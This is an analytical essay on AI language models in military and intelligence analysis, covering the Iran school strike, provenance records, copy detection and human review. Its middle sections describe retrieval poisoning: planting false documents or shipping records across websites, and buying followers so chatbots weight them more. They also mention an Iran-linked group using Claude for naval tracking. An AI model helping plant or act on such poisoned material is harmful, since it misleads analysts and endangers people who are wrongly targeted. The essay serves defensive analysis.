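Most of the available evidence suggests that people, not AI, were responsible for the strike on the Iranian school. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former military officials and others familiar with the campaign blamed humans. CNN (2026) reported in July that senior commanders had bypassed database warnings that intelligence on potential targets was severely out of date. Its three sources said the commanders then approved some strikes, including the one on the school.

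If this is right, the database still recorded the doubt and commanders went ahead anyway. A language model that included every warning in its summary would not have prevented that.

Age is a problem for target lists for the same reason it was for the FBI's closed cases. A former senior defense official, quoted in AlterNet's *Officials say Trump relied on false intel to spin school bombing*, said that a possible target "may not necessarily be reviewed again until a strike is considered". There was little time for such a review in Iran, where US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

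Rechecking each of 1,000 targets for an hour would take 125 people one eight-hour shift. That seems manageable for the US military, especially since it could have done much of the work before the war. The retired general Jack Shanahan said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. But he also described targeting as a withered career field, and said that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs.

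### Data as a target

The ship report and the outdated records were apparently accidents. Sam Bresnick and Emelia Probasco (2026), in *The Data Is the Target*, argue that as militaries rely more on AI to analyze large amounts of data, corrupting that data becomes a possible military strategy. The United States, Russia, China and Israel are all adopting AI systems that support military decisions, so each could gain from corrupting an adversary's data and be harmed if its own were corrupted.

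Schuler describes an Iran-linked group that used Claude to help build software for tracking US naval forces from public information, including the transponder signals of ships and aircraft. The US Navy could mislead such software by broadcasting false positions. An enemy could likewise publish false shipping records for an American analyst's chatbot to retrieve. There is no evidence that anybody did this in the case of the Chinese ship. But a chatbot that mixes public and classified material gives outsiders a way to influence a classified report.

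Someone who wanted an innocent person on a list could post the same accusation on several websites in different words. They might also buy followers for the accounts that posted it, since every model Schuster and colleagues tested gave more weight to sources with larger audiences.

This is an old tactic, which the French used in Algeria to encourage false suspicion. It is also difficult, because attackers usually can't see which documents a service retrieves or whether a planted one worked, and classified channels are harder to reach than websites. The main change is that a successful lie can now reach more people. A rumor planted with one informer reaches one handler, whereas a planted document can turn up in the answers a chatbot gives to every analyst who asks about the subject. If those analysts file reports based on the answers, later chatbot searches may find those reports as well.

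### What US agencies have disclosed

In March 2026 the FBI posted a request to vendors, on behalf of the Threat Screening Center, for AI for the terrorist watchlist. One of its six requirements was "Predictive Modeling Using Enhanced Data with Traceable Lineage". Daniel Boguslaw's *Minority Report* described the request in the magazine Reason in July 2026. The FBI declined to comment.

The quoted requirement asks for software that compares new data with existing records and predicts *where additional relevant information* might be found in other systems. This doesn't quite support Boguslaw's conclusion that the center wants AI to help predict who might be a terrorist. The software sounds more like a tool for finding records than one for classifying people. Still, software that links people by "similarity" and "pattern alignment" could easily lead to new nominations, especially under the watchlist's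 exceptions for people connected to suspects. A request for information is an early step and does not show that the FBI has bought anything.

The demand for traceable lineage and "documented source attribution" is encouraging, but its value depends on how far back each claim is traced. An engineer could satisfy it by recording only which database each fact came from. Even if every claim in Parhat's file had been traced to a State Department document, the tribunal would still not have known who originally made it.

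Outsiders have little chance of checking such details at the Department of Homeland Security. Federal agencies are supposed to publish inventories of the AI they use, but Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argue in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that the department and ICE have not met even the Trump administration's minimal transparency standards. If the inventory listed no language models for ICE's watchlisting team, that would therefore be weak evidence that the team doesn't use them.

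### Keeping the origin attached to the claim

The most useful safeguard is a record of each claim's path from its first source, with dates and grades. Shao and colleagues' results strengthen the case for this, because the best models can now combine reports almost perfectly when they have such information. The record should use separate entries for "unknown" and "none", so that an untested neighbor is not treated as unreliable.

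A service shouldn't expect the model to work out reliability from the text instead. In a small trial, *ConflictScore* (2026) had a model rate how trustworthy documents were before it revised its answers to general-knowledge questions, and its score rose only from 85.03 to 85.19. Models' stated ratings can also differ from their behavior. When Schuster and colleagues asked models directly which of two sources was more credible, the answers significantly contradicted the models' earlier choices in 38 of 195 comparisons.

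Recording which sources each report relied on also makes it possible to retract a mistake. Canceling the boarding did not by itself remove the false report from every system that had received it. If another analyst's chatbot retrieves a surviving copy, the copy will look like an official intelligence report about nuclear components. To find and correct every later report that relied on the false one, the military would need a record of which ones did.

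### Finding shared origins

Much of the existing material has no such record, so services will want software that detects copies, but copies are hard to distinguish from independent reports. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) tested programs that measure how similar two texts are in meaning. The programs rated independent reports of an event almost as similar to the original article as rewritten copies. Two honest witnesses to one meeting should describe much the same thing, so a program that merges similar reports could discard the best corroboration in the file.

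Shared mistakes are a better clue to copying than shared correct details. Two witnesses might both correctly name the street where a meeting took place, but they are unlikely to misspell the host's name in the same unusual way unless one copied from the other. Identical wording also made Garland suspect a single source in Parhat's case. A language model that rewrites every report in fresh prose would erase this evidence, which is a good reason to keep the originals and compare those.

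An enemy could also exploit copy detection by publishing a real witness's words online, so that the witness seems to have copied a website. The software should therefore flag possible copies and let a person investigate and decide whether to discount them.

When nobody can establish how the reports are connected, the model could calculate the probability twice, once treating them as independent and once as copies. In the example with six agreeing reports, the probabilities would be 98 and 78 percent. An official who would act at either figure can go ahead, but one who would act only at the higher figure needs to find out more first.

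### Letting the model leave a question open

Often the right answer is that the reports don't settle the matter. Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered" to their test, in which nothing in the tables showed which version was right. When no sources were named, eight of the 13 models gave this option a probability below 10 percent, and only one gave it more than 50 percent. Newer models may well do better, but a service should test this before relying on them.

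A model that refuses to answer too often is also useless, so the test needs cases the model should answer as well as cases it should refuse. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes asking the same question with a verified update, a plausible false update, or too little evidence. Researchers would count how often the model changes its answer when it should and when it shouldn't. They would also vary the source's authority separately from how persuasively the claim is written. An intelligence service could build such a test from invented cases, and it would be cheap to run. Shao and colleagues paid $99.45 for 57,600 answers from four commercial models.

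Even when a model abstains, an analyst on a deadline can rephrase the question until it gives a conclusion, or delete the caveats before sending the report. Keeping the full exchange with the report would at least let a reviewer notice this.

### Review with time to disagree

Human review can work, as it did when officials stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship. But they had to question a report that commanders had already accepted, with aircraft in the air. Comparing the draft with the manifest before the analyst sent it would have been much easier.

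A good reviewer would read the original reports and write down a conclusion before seeing the model's conclusion. Otherwise they may adjust their reading to fit it, as Edwards's students may have done. The reviewer also needs the authority to delay an operation, and far more time than Lavender's reviewers reportedly took.

Reading all of a large file would use up most of the time the model saves. A reasonable compromise is to check in full only the few claims that the decision depends on. In the ship case, that was a single claim about the cargo. Supervisors can test whether reviewers are really checking by giving them some drafts with known errors and counting how many they correct. If reviewers approve nearly all of these drafts, the service should slow down or stop acting on the reports.
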